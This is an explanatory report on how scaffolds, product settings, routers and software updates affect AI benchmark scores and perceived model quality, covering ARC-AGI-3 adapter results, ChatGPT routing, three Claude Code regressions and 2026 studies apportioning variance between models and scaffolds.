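At maximum effort, the adapter raised the score by 35.9 points and cut the cost by a third. The two scores that news reports often compared, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the small differences among the adapter's results may be due to chance.

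Under the standard scaffold, increasing effort from low to maximum raised the score from 17.5% to 62.7%. Under the adapter, all six scores were within 3.2 points of one another. A likely reason is that the standard scaffold makes the model work out much of the game again before each move, which it does better with more effort, while the adapter lets it build on conclusions it has already reached. The games may also be too easy for Astra under the adapter to show what extra effort adds, since a score of 98% leaves almost no room for improvement.

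Under the standard scaffold, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as it did at low effort, which is odd. Without private reasoning, it may have done more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the scaffold keeps. At low effort, it may have done that thinking in private, and the scaffold would then have discarded it. ARC Prize does not offer an explanation.

The adapter also raised the score with reasoning turned off, from 35.2% to 96.7%. There should be little private reasoning to retain at that setting, so most of this gain probably comes from compaction or from some other difference in what the model could see of its earlier moves. ARC Prize would have to test the adapter's features separately to find out.

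Astra was also good at working with limited memory. Under the standard scaffold, it wrote notes in its own shorthand for objects, rules and unfinished plans. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the turn and the player's position, what it is carrying and the direction it faces. The standard test therefore measures skill at writing notes as well as at playing the games, and a model that solves the puzzles well but writes poor notes will score badly.

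With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after models could complete the games. It does not regard the result as proof of artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real situations.

By November, models from several companies had scored close to 100%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed a provider adapter to reach 100%. Under the standard scaffold it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives 79% for Claude Fable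 5.2 under the standard scaffold, so the model's 97.72% presumably also comes from an adapter.

| Model | Standard scaffold | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.00% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.72% |

Anthropic's model led by almost nine points under the standard scaffold, while OpenAI's model led by about two points on the best listed scores. The second lead is small and close to the ceiling, so it is weak evidence of which model is better at the games. Still, which model ranks first depends on which set of scores is used.

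### Whether the standard scaffold changed, and who can use the adapter

In July, OpenAI complained about a scaffold that discarded reasoning. In September, ARC Prize described a standard scaffold that lets models carry notes forward. Models could already do this before the complaint. The original prompt allowed notes, the June prompt made this explicit, and OpenAI's own account in July mentions "brief accompanying notes". ARC Prize's September report and testing policy mention no change to the standard scaffold after June, and its changelog lists only new scoring rules and updated versions of some games. The design apparently stayed the same, while ARC Prize gave it a name and described it more clearly.

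The effect of the spending limit is less certain. ARC Prize's policy caps a run at $10,000, but every Astra run in the table cost more than that. ARC Prize had also announced a maximum cost per game in June. If those limits stopped some earlier models before they finished, a larger budget may explain part of the rise from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%.

Customers can use settings like those the adapter relies on, retained reasoning and compaction. In its July post, OpenAI says both are available through its Responses API and recommends them to developers. With GPT-5.6, the API retains reasoning automatically if the developer sends the previous response's ID with each new request. Compaction is a separate setting. ARC Prize documents both of its scaffolds in its open-source testing code.

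ClawBeat's *OpenAI will sell you Astra, but not the system that scored 98.6%* (2026) repeats a headline from The New Stack that suggests otherwise. The headline may be true of a finished game-playing product, but it is misleading about the memory settings. But customers don't benefit from those settings just by choosing the right model. A company that uses OpenAI's older Chat Completions API, or writes a scaffold that drops the reasoning between calls, may get results closer to those in the standard column.

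### Did the score come from the scaffold?

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard scaffold at maximum effort. Constantin also corrects a widespread comparison, which had appeared in the same outlet's own coverage, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra achieved that score with the adapter, while Sol used the standard scaffold. With the standard scaffold, Astra scored 62.7%.

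The headline goes too far. Changing only the scaffold raised Astra's score at maximum effort from 62.7% to 98.6%, so the scaffold explains that gain. But Astra scored 62.7% on the standard scaffold, where GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% a few months earlier. Even allowing for the new prompt and a larger budget, most of that improvement must come from the model.

The adapter's settings also would not give just any model a score near 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% in OpenAI's own test with retained reasoning and compaction. That test used the public games, so the score is not exactly comparable with Astra's 98.6%, but a difference in the games is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Good memory settings preserve what a model has worked out, which helps much less if the model has misunderstood the game.

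Weaker models still score very low on ARC Prize's list. Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 2.82% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 3.26%, although both came out after ARC Prize introduced the adapter category. The list doesn't show which scaffold each model used, which makes these scores weaker evidence.

A scaffold built for the benchmark may do much more for a weak model. ARC Prize gave its first 2026 milestone prize to Tufa Labs, whose system uses a small open model. The scaffold turns each game into Python variables, and the model plays by writing and running code. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs later won the full ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. The headline might fit a system like that better, though changes to the model may also have contributed to the final score. Astra's adapter contains no strategy for the games, so Astra still had to work out the rules of each one.

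## Product settings, routers and updates that change behaviour without changing the model

In the ARC-AGI-3 tests, OpenAI and ARC Prize chose the memory settings and reported them. People who use ChatGPT or Claude Code mostly leave such settings to the companies that make them, which can change the settings at any time without changing the weights or the model name in the menu.

Several pieces of software can come between a model and its users. The product adds a system prompt to each request and sets a default reasoning effort. A router may choose which model receives the request, and a fallback may switch to a smaller or older model when the user reaches a limit. Filters can block a request or an answer. OpenAI runs real-time checks on some biology and cybersecurity requests, and its *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* warns that these checks occasionally affect legitimate requests. A refusal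 in ChatGPT is therefore weak evidence that the model couldn't have answered.

### One name for several models

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the name covered a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones and a router that chose between them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the router considered the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Once a user reached a usage limit, a "mini" version of each model took over. Two people could therefore ask "GPT-5" the same question and get answers from different models.

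OpenAI also kept training the router, using data on when users switched models, which answers they preferred and which answers were correct. This can change the product's performance even if the models stay the same. Suppose the fast model is right on 50% of a set of questions and the reasoning model on 80%. If the router sends a random 60% of the questions to the reasoning model, the product scores 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68%. If the share falls to 40%, the score falls to 62%. A good router loses less accuracy, because it keeps sending the reasoning model the questions that the fast model would get wrong.

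OpenAI ran its launch benchmarks at high reasoning effort, which it described as the upper limit of what a ChatGPT user might experience. The results don't measure how well the product answered questions that the router sent to the fast model.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* describes manual settings that OpenAI added soon after the launch. OpenAI also extended automatic switching to new purposes. In September 2025 it began testing a router that could send individual messages in a conversation about a sensitive or emotional topic to a different model, according to a company statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced. By mid-2026, the Instant setting for GPT-5.5 could pass a request to the Thinking model, and OpenAI noted that brief reasoning might not appear on screen.

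Some routers choose among models from different companies. GitHub's *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 among the options. The choice depends partly on which models are available at the time, so the same request may go to a different company's model when demand is high.

### How ChatGPT chooses a model now

OpenAI said at the launch of GPT-5 that it planned to combine the fast and reasoning models. For paying users of ChatGPT's chat window, it did so in August 2026, when a single model began to handle both quick answers and longer reasoning, as OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) explains. Moving the thinking slider now mostly changes the effort, although the highest setting still brings in a different model. In October 2026 the main choices worked like this:

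| What the user has | What runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 at Instant, Medium, High or Extra High | GPT-6 Sol |
| GPT-6 at Pro | GPT-6 Astra |
| A free account | A smaller model, Luna |
| A $200 Pro plan that has reached its weekly GPT-6 Pro limit | GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium |

OpenAI's pages are inconsistent about which Luna model free users get. Its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list GPT-6 Luna, with a rollout from 8 October, but its help page still listed GPT-5.6 Luna at the end of that month.

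In most company and university workspaces, Instant no longer moves to a higher thinking level by itself, but older models may still automatically route requests for safety or personal finance, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*. A full model name can also refer to more than one version. The August update produced a version of GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday chat, while ChatGPT's Work mode and Codex kept the earlier one. A coding score for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex may therefore be a poor guide to the GPT-5.6 Sol in the chat window.

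### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026 many users complained that Claude had become worse at programming. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the company's products. The case is close to a natural experiment because the products changed while, by Anthropic's account, the API and the software that runs the models were unaffected.

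| Change | Introduced | Repaired | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

In the first change, Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium, because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks. Users could switch back, and Anthropic added notices to remind them, but most stayed on medium. After the complaints, Anthropic set the default to extra high for Opus 4.7 and high for its other models.

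The second change was meant to make resuming an old session cheaper. Repeated input is cheaper only while Anthropic has it stored, and the stored copy was gone once a session had been idle for over an hour. Claude Code was therefore supposed to delete old reasoning once before resending the history. A bug made it keep deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Each request included an instruction to keep only the most recent block of reasoning, so the history still showed the model's past edits but not the reasons for them. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current task was lost. Anthropic believes the bug also used up customers' allowances faster, because the history kept changing and the stored copy couldn't be reused.

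The third change was an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic added it because Opus 4.7 tended to write at length. Engineers later removed lines from the system prompt to measure their effects, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop with the instruction in place for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or explain whether 3% means percentage points. It attributes the harm to the length limit in combination with other prompt changes, so the same instruction might do less damage in a different prompt.

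Customers who called the API from their own programs avoided all three problems because the changes were in Claude Code. Claude Code set the effort level, requested the deletion of the reasoning and supplied the length limit, and the API carried out those requests as usual. A program that requested high effort and sent its full history and its own instructions would have got the same behaviour as before. Claude Code users saw a familiar model name above worse answers, so they blamed the model.

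### Why Anthropic's tests missed the problems

Anthropic had measured the effect of lower effort but misjudged how much users would mind. The other two problems got through its tests. The reasoning bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Automated tests rarely imitate such sessions, though users often return to them. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 on his own computer and estimated that he spent more time in them than in recently started ones. Many Anthropic employees were also using a different build of Claude Code, and an unrelated change to the display hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

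The length limit passed several weeks of testing because the tests didn't include the evaluation that later revealed the drop. It was introduced on the same day as Opus 4.7, so anyone who switched to the new model that day also got the new prompt, and could easily have blamed the model for the prompt's effect.

The dates help separate the causes. From 26 March to 7 April, some users had both lower effort and missing reasoning. From 11 to 15 April, none of the three changes should have affected users who had installed the latest version, so their complaints from those days need another explanation. Daily scores for Claude Code and the API would strengthen Anthropic's account, but it did not publish them.

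InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code session files. Laurenzo found that Claude had become more likely to edit code before researching it, and that its reasoning had become shallower. These findings fit the first two changes well, but the session files alone can't show which change was responsible. InfoQ also reports complaints that Claude Code passes some work to Haiku, a cheaper model, and shows this only in its detailed logs. Anthropic's account doesn't mention this.

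### Thirty-five releases with the same model

Scaffold updates are so frequent that users can easily miss them. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted about 12 releases a week for Codex and 10 for Qwen Code, Alibaba's command-line coding agent, compared with fewer than one for the code editor VS Code. Many of these agents update automatically.

To measure what the updates do, they tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with one fixed model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, running on their own server. Each release attempted 50 bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified twice, with a ten-minute limit per attempt, for 3,500 runs in total. The sample had 20 easy, 25 medium and 5 hard tasks.

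The releases solved between 23% and 39% of the tasks, with an average of 30.5%. Scores showed no statistically significant trend, and one of the earliest releases had the highest. Token use rose much more clearly, from an average of about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest. The initial prompt had grown by about 8%, and the agent took 18% more turns, each of which sent the history again.

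Version 0.1.5 of the scaffold came out a day after version 0.1.4 and solved the same 26% of tasks, but used 52% more tokens. Developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how the scaffold presents tool results to the model. The new code passed the project's automated tests, which check whether the software works but not how well the agent does its job or how much it costs.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues are too confident in attributing the ups and downs in the success rate to the scaffold. Their evidence is that the two runs of a task had the same outcome 87.7% of the time. But if 12.3% of pairs differ, chance alone gives each release's score a standard error of about √(0.123 ÷ 200), or 2.5 points. The best and worst of 35 equally good releases would then typically differ by about 10 points. The actual difference was 16 points, so some releases probably were better than others, but a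 change of a few points from one release to the next could easily be due to chance.

The increase in tokens is much too large and steady to be due to chance. The flat success rate is less certain, because the ten-minute limit may have lowered the success rate of later releases that took more turns. The study also covers only one scaffold and one model, and a stronger model might make better use of the added features.

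### How to diagnose a change in quality

These cases suggest a way to investigate an AI product that seems to have become worse. It works best if the user saved a set of tasks, with clear pass or fail results, while the product was still working well.

1. *Call the same model through the API.* Use the model's exact name, a fixed prompt and the same effort as in earlier tests. If the API results are steady while the product's have fallen, the cause is probably in the product.
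2. *Restore earlier settings one at a time.* Set the effort back to its old level, then separately try an older release of the scaffold. Test a session that has been idle as well as a new one, since the Claude Code bug would not have appeared in a new session.
3. *Remove lines from the system prompt one at a time.* This is how Anthropic found the effect of the length limit. If two lines have the same effect, removing either may change nothing, so it is worth testing suspicious lines together too.
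4. *Repeat the runs.* A single failure can be bad luck, and so can a small fall in a benchmark score.

Detecting a small change in performance takes a large test. Suppose two versions each attempt their own set of n tasks once and solve about half of them. The difference between their scores has a standard error of √(0.5 ÷ n). With 500 tasks per version, this is 3.2 percentage points, so a drop of 3 points could easily be chance. It takes about 2,200 tasks per version for a 3-point drop to equal two standard errors. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number needed, because differences in difficulty then largely cancel out.

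A fall in the API results doesn't prove that the weights changed, either. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in the systems that run Claude, which made its answers worse in August and September 2025. One sent some Sonnet 4 requests, 0.8% at first and 16% in the worst hour, to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. The third was a compiler bug that could remove the most probable token from consideration. Amazon's and Google's cloud services avoided the last two faults and most of the first, so calling the model through another provider would have been a useful extra check.

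With open models, the program that runs the weights can also greatly affect behaviour. In *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), the small model Qwen2.5-7B copied doubled braces from an example in its prompt when it requested tools. One program recognised none of the tool requests in 1,734 replies, while another, llama.cpp, could read them. Someone who tested only the first program would have concluded that the model couldn't use tools.

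### What outsiders cannot check

Customers can test Claude Code against the API, but they can't inspect the weights behind either. Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that Anthropic has said it doesn't change a model's weights after release without changing the version number. Outsiders have to trust this, because new weights and a server fault could cause the same drop in test scores.

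Hosted products such as ChatGPT are harder to test than command-line tools. Users can often reinstall an older release of a coding agent, but they can't go back to last month's ChatGPT. OpenAI can change the instructions it adds on its servers, or try a new setting on some users, and leave the others with nothing to compare. OpenAI said in 2025 that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, but outsiders have no independent record of the router's choice to check the answer against.

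## Measuring the model's share and the scaffold's share

An investigator can find out why one product became worse by comparing it with an earlier version, but measuring how much models and scaffolds each contribute to good scores requires testing several models with several scaffolds. Researchers published a number of these analyses in 2026. Some researchers attributed most of the variation in scores to the scaffold, and others attributed almost none to it. Much of the disagreement comes from which models and scaffolds they compared and how they calculated the shares.

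### Every model in every scaffold

The cleanest design is a crossed experiment, in which every model runs in every scaffold on the same tasks. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, split each score from such an experiment into five parts:

**score = mean + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + noise**

The mean is the average of all the scores. A model's effect is its average score across all the scaffolds minus the mean, and a scaffold's effect is its average score across all the models minus the mean. The interaction is the average score of a model-scaffold pair minus the sum of the mean and the two effects, so it is positive when a model does better in a scaffold than you would expect from their separate averages. Noise is the difference between the score of one run and the average of repeated runs of the same pair. You need repeated runs to separate noise from interaction.

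Suppose two models each run in two scaffolds, with no noise:

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Model B | 70 | 74 | 72 |
| Average | 55 | 67 | 61 |

The model effects are −11 for A and +11 for B, and the scaffold effects are −6 for scaffold 1 and +6 for scaffold 2. From these effects alone, A should score 61 − 11 − 6 = 44 in scaffold 1. It scores 40, so the interaction for that pair is −4. The interaction is +4 for A in scaffold 2, +4 for B in scaffold 1 and −4 for B in scaffold 2.

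Researchers turn the effects into shares by squaring each one and adding up the squares over the four pairs. This gives 4 × 11² = 484 for the models, 4 × 6² = 144 for the scaffolds and 4 × 4² = 64 for the interaction. The total is 692, so the shares are 70% model, 21% scaffold and 9% interaction.

A second experiment replaces A with model C, which scores 66 in scaffold 1 and 72 in scaffold 2, and keeps model B and both scaffolds the same. The model effects shrink to 1.5 points either way, the scaffold effects to 2.5 and the interaction to 0.5. The shares become 26% model, 71% scaffold and 3% interaction. Moving from scaffold 1 to scaffold 2 adds only 5 points on average, compared with 12 in the first experiment, but the scaffold's share more than triples because C is almost as good as B.

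A share therefore describes the set of models and scaffolds in an experiment. A scaffold share of 71% doesn't mean that the scaffold does 71% of the work, or that the model would keep 29% of its score without one. Squaring also exaggerates the larger effect. In the first experiment, the models' averages differ by 22 points and the scaffolds' by 12. The model difference is less than twice the scaffold difference, but the model share is more than three times the scaffold share. Differences in points are usually more useful than shares for choosing a product.

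### Close models in very different scaffolds

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the best-known argument for a large scaffold share in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. They claim that on long tasks, among models of similar strength, scores often vary at least as much with the scaffold as with the model (the "Binding Constraint Thesis"). They reason that a model receives only the context that the scaffold builds for it, and can recover from an error only if the scaffold reports it. A better model may make fewer mistakes, but it can't add a feedback step that the scaffold lacks.

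To test the thesis, they ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs for each pair of model and scaffold. The minimal scaffold did not retry, compress the context or check the output. The improved scaffold added compression, a simpler description of the tools and retries after a tool failed. The full scaffold also made the agent check each step, looked for repeated actions and could return to an earlier state.

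| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the scaffold for a given model moved the score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a given scaffold moved it by 2.5 to 5. These scores, by the method above, give shares of about 3% for the model, 88% for the scaffold and 9% for their interaction, which includes any remaining noise.

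Zhang and colleagues instead report that scores vary 7.8 times as much across scaffolds as across models. Wang and colleagues prove that interaction between model and scaffold adds the same amount to the numerator and denominator of this kind of ratio. Here the interaction makes up about three-quarters of the variance across models, so the ratio greatly understates how many times larger the scaffold's main effect is than the model's.

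Zhang and colleagues picked models that were close together on a coding leaderboard and designed the scaffolds to differ, which made a large scaffold share likely. The experiment is still useful to a team choosing among several equally good models, because it suggests that improving a poor scaffold can help more than switching models. It doesn't show that scaffolds matter more than models in general, and the researchers don't claim that their ratio is universal. The range of scaffolds also matters. METR found no clear difference between scaffolds in its own comparison, but all of them were well developed.

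Every pair of models in the experiment changed order at least once between scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues count six reversals in nine comparisons and treat them as evidence that models and scaffolds interact. Three of the six depend on a lead of half a percentage point, which is one attempt out of 200, so they could easily be due to chance.

They also cite results from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer coding tasks. Six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a shared scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when it moved from that scaffold to Claude Code. This comparison has the same limitation, because the six models were closely matched and only one model changed scaffolds, to one that its own developer built.

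### HAL and the effect of controlling for cost

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard covers a wider range of models and tasks. Kapoor and colleagues built it partly because earlier results were hard to compare. Others had tested four or more of its models in the same scaffold on only two of its nine benchmarks. For most benchmarks, Kapoor's team used a specialist scaffold from earlier research, and on three they also ran a generalist scaffold with the same tools and prompts for every kind of task.

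The specialist scaffold scored higher than the generalist one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce results from published research, and in 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 bug fixes. The generalist cost less in 20 of these 24 comparisons. On Online Mind2Web, which uses live websites, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use scaffold and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct.

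A single model's score can differ greatly between scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues quote HAL results for SWE-bench Verified Mini in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in the specialist scaffold and 34% in the generalist, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Both gaps are 34 points, or 17 of the 50 tasks, which is too many to put down to chance. Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the scaffold's effect on cost with two HAL runs whose accuracy differed by only two points. GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171, and Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost $1,577. Those runs used different models as well as different scaffolds, so the scaffold may not explain the whole ninefold difference.

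Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used HAL data to ask whether models or scaffolds explain more of the variation in performance. They measured performance in log-odds, a scale on which a rise from 94% to 95% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 51%. They first predicted each result from its cost and benchmark, which explained about half of the variation. Adding the identity of the scaffold then improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model.

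However, because the regression controls for cost, its result is about performance at a given price. Stronger models tend to be more expensive, so the cost of a run already accounts for some of the difference between strong and weak models. If one model costs ten times as much as another and scores higher by exactly the amount that the price trend predicts, the regression attributes the difference to cost rather than to the model. Scaffolds clearly affect performance at a given price. On CORE-Bench Hard, switching from the generalist scaffold to a specialist one sometimes gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost.

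Gundlach and colleagues note that their results depend heavily on their baseline, HAL's generalist scaffold. A weaker baseline would make every other scaffold look better. They also warn that a specialist scaffold may fit its benchmark too closely to work as well elsewhere.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026), from a Stanford-led team, analyses a larger set of HAL results without controlling for cost. It estimates that the standard deviation among scaffolds is 0.79 on the log-odds scale, compared with 0.78 among models. The figure for models is fairly precise, with a 95% interval of 0.52 to 1.07. The interval for scaffolds runs from 0.06 to 1.74, so they could matter hardly at all or about twice as much as models. HAL has only 13 scaffolds, and 11 of them appear on a single benchmark. Without the control for cost, the HAL results don't clearly show whether scaffolds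 or models vary more.

### When most combinations are missing

Public leaderboards have many more scaffolds than HAL, but most of those scaffolds run with very few models. Suppose a company submits its own model in its own scaffold, the pair scores 10 points above average, and nobody tests either one in another combination. The model might account for all 10 points, or the scaffold might, and there is no way to calculate which from the scores.

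Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, found this problem throughout the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Its 166 usable runs include 111 models and 65 scaffolds, but 93 of the models appear in only one scaffold. Bulut fitted a statistical model of this form:

**log-odds of solving a task = model ability + scaffold ability + pair adjustment − task difficulty**

The shares cover only the variation due to the model, the scaffold and the pairing of the two, so they exclude differences in task difficulty. Across all 166 runs, they are 53% for the model, 38% for the scaffold and 9% for the pairing. Bulut warns against trusting the 38%, because for most of these runs the split depends largely on the statistical assumptions.

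To get a better estimate, Bulut repeatedly removed runs whose model appeared in only one scaffold, or whose scaffold had only one model, until no such runs were left. The remaining 35 runs cover 10 models and 10 scaffolds, and the shares are 81% model, 14% scaffold and 5% pair. The scaffold share fell from 38% to 14%, as one would expect if the full analysis had attributed to scaffolds some effects that came from models. But with so few runs, the 95% interval for the scaffold share is 2% to 39%, which still includes 38%.

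Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, provides better evidence. More than half of its 55 models appear in several scaffolds, and most runs include five attempts at each task. Bulut's shares for the benchmark's 143 runs are 88% for the model, 8% for the scaffold (with an interval of 4% to 14%) and 4% for the particular pairing of the two.

Bulut also checked how well the analysis predicts runs that weren't included in it. When other runs had included both the model and the scaffold, the prediction missed the actual Terminal-Bench score by 4.1 points on average. Using the average score of the same model's other runs instead missed by 4.9 points. So once the model is known, knowing the scaffold reduces the average error by 0.8 points.

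A conference paper, *How good is your harness?*, analyses the same benchmark and concludes that choosing the best scaffold gains about as much as choosing the best model. The two analyses may conflict partly because they measure different things. If one scaffold is exceptional and most of the others are nearly equal, choosing the best one can bring a large gain even though scaffolds account for a small share of the variance. Variance is also based on squared differences, so although the variance among models in Bulut's analysis is about 11 times the variance among scaffolds, a typical difference between models is only about 3.3 times as large as one between scaffolds. Even a ratio of 3.3 doesn't fit well with roughly equal gains, so the two analyses probably also differ in their data or methods.

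The models on these leaderboards differ widely in ability, which increases the model's share of the variance. The SWE-bench Verified runs date from October 2023 to September 2026, and their scores range from 0.4% to 79.2%. Across such a wide range, even a scaffold that adds 10 points accounts for little of the total variance. Bulut's results and those of Zhang and colleagues are therefore compatible, because scaffolds can determine the order of a few closely matched models even when models explain most of the differences in scores over three years.

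Bulut's shares don't measure causal effects, because each team chose its model and scaffold together, and a team with a strong model may also have built a better scaffold. The shares are also sensitive to bad data. Two of the leaderboard's files wrongly recorded all or most tasks as failures. Bulut excluded them, but found that including them would have made the pair variance more than five times as large, because the analysis treats an incorrect score of zero as a very poor match between model and scaffold.

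### Whether tasks count towards the total

The smallest scaffold share comes from Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, which presents a corrected version of SWE-bench Pro. They ran three models in three scaffolds on all 642 tasks, with one counted attempt per task:

| | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
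| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The task explains 31.7% of the variance, the model 2.65%, the scaffold 0.29% and the interaction between model and scaffold 0.36%. The other 65% is variation between runs that none of these explains. Inkling's average is more than 8 points below Kimi K3's, so the model's small share of the variance doesn't mean that the choice of model hardly matters.

The percentages are small because Dan and colleagues divide the variance of individual outcomes, each of which is either solved or failed. Most of that variance arises because some tasks are much harder than others and because an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. These differences largely average out when researchers compare scores over hundreds of tasks. Comparing the 0.29% with Bulut's 14% doesn't show that scaffolds matter far less on this benchmark, because Bulut's total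 leaves out differences between tasks.

Without the task and the unexplained part, 3.3% remains, which divides into about 80% model, 9% scaffold and 11% interaction. These shares are more comparable to Bulut's, but they are still shares of raw scores, while Bulut's are on the log-odds scale, so small differences between the two sets mean little.

Most of the model share comes from Inkling. If we use only the six averages for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, the model share falls from about 80% to about 33%, and interaction accounts for half of the variance. Those six averages are so close together that much of this interaction is probably noise. They are also close to 100%, so a better scaffold could hardly raise them, but it could still reduce token use. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent but only 1.3 million in Pi.

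### A full grid on medical tasks

*MedicalHarness* avoids several of these problems. Wang and colleagues ran five models in five scaffolds, including Codex and Claude Code, on 107 medical tasks. They repeated every combination three times so they could separate noise from interaction between model and scaffold. The tasks cover clinical calculations, searches through long patient histories, work with clinical data, and hospital administration in a web browser. They ran all the models on their own servers with the same settings and gave every attempt a one-hour limit.

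Averaged over the four kinds of task, the model accounts for 58% of the variance in scores, the scaffold for 12%, the interaction for 12% and noise for 18%. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, some of that noise would have counted as interaction. The shares vary by task. In searches of patient histories, the scaffold accounts for 25% alone and 40% together with the interaction. In work with clinical data, where agents rarely succeeded, noise accounts for 40%, slightly more than the model.

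Here too, removing models can change whether the scaffold or the model has the larger effect. With all five models, scores on the patient histories vary 0.64 times as much across scaffolds as across models. With the same tasks and scaffolds but only the three models that the paper presents in most detail, the ratio is 1.45.

Much of the difference between scaffolds came from whether the agent gave an answer at all. To check this, Wang and colleagues compared the scaffolds on the calculations and patient histories, using only questions that an agent had answered in all five scaffolds. In eight of ten combinations of model and task type, the best and worst scaffolds then differed by only 2 to 6 percentage points. The share of questions answered differed by as much as 54 points. In the ZeroClaw scaffold, the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reached the time limit in 50 of 96 attempts at the calculations.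 A low score in this experiment may therefore mean that the agent never finished, and a longer time limit or a reminder to submit might help more than a better model.

No scaffold was best for every model. The best scaffold had a statistically clear lead over the second-best in only two of the 20 combinations of model and task type, and in both it was Claude Code with GPT-OSS-120B. The study used open models with 26 to 120 billion weights, so the shares it measured may not hold for the much stronger models that most people use in Codex and Claude Code.

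### How reliably a leaderboard ranks models

Variance shares describe the past results of a particular set of models and scaffolds. Someone using a leaderboard to choose a model usually wants to know whether the ranking would hold with different tasks or another scaffold. Hardy and colleagues calculate this as a reliability between 0 and 1, the share of the differences in measured standing that comes from lasting differences between models. For ranking models, their formula is:

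**model reliability = M ÷ (M + TM/t + MS/s + E/(t × s))**

M is the variance of the model effects, which is what the ranking should reflect. TM is the variance from some models being better at particular tasks, and MS is the variance from some models doing better in particular scaffolds. E is the unexplained remainder. The number of tasks is t and the number of scaffolds is s. The scaffold effect itself doesn't appear, because a scaffold that raises every model by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged.

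A buyer may instead want to rank complete products, each with a fixed model and scaffold. In that case a good scaffold, or a good match between the two, is part of what the ranking should reflect:

**pair reliability = (M + S + MS) ÷ (M + S + MS + (TM + TS + E)/t)**

S is the variance of the scaffold effects, and TS is the variance that arises because some scaffolds are better for particular tasks.

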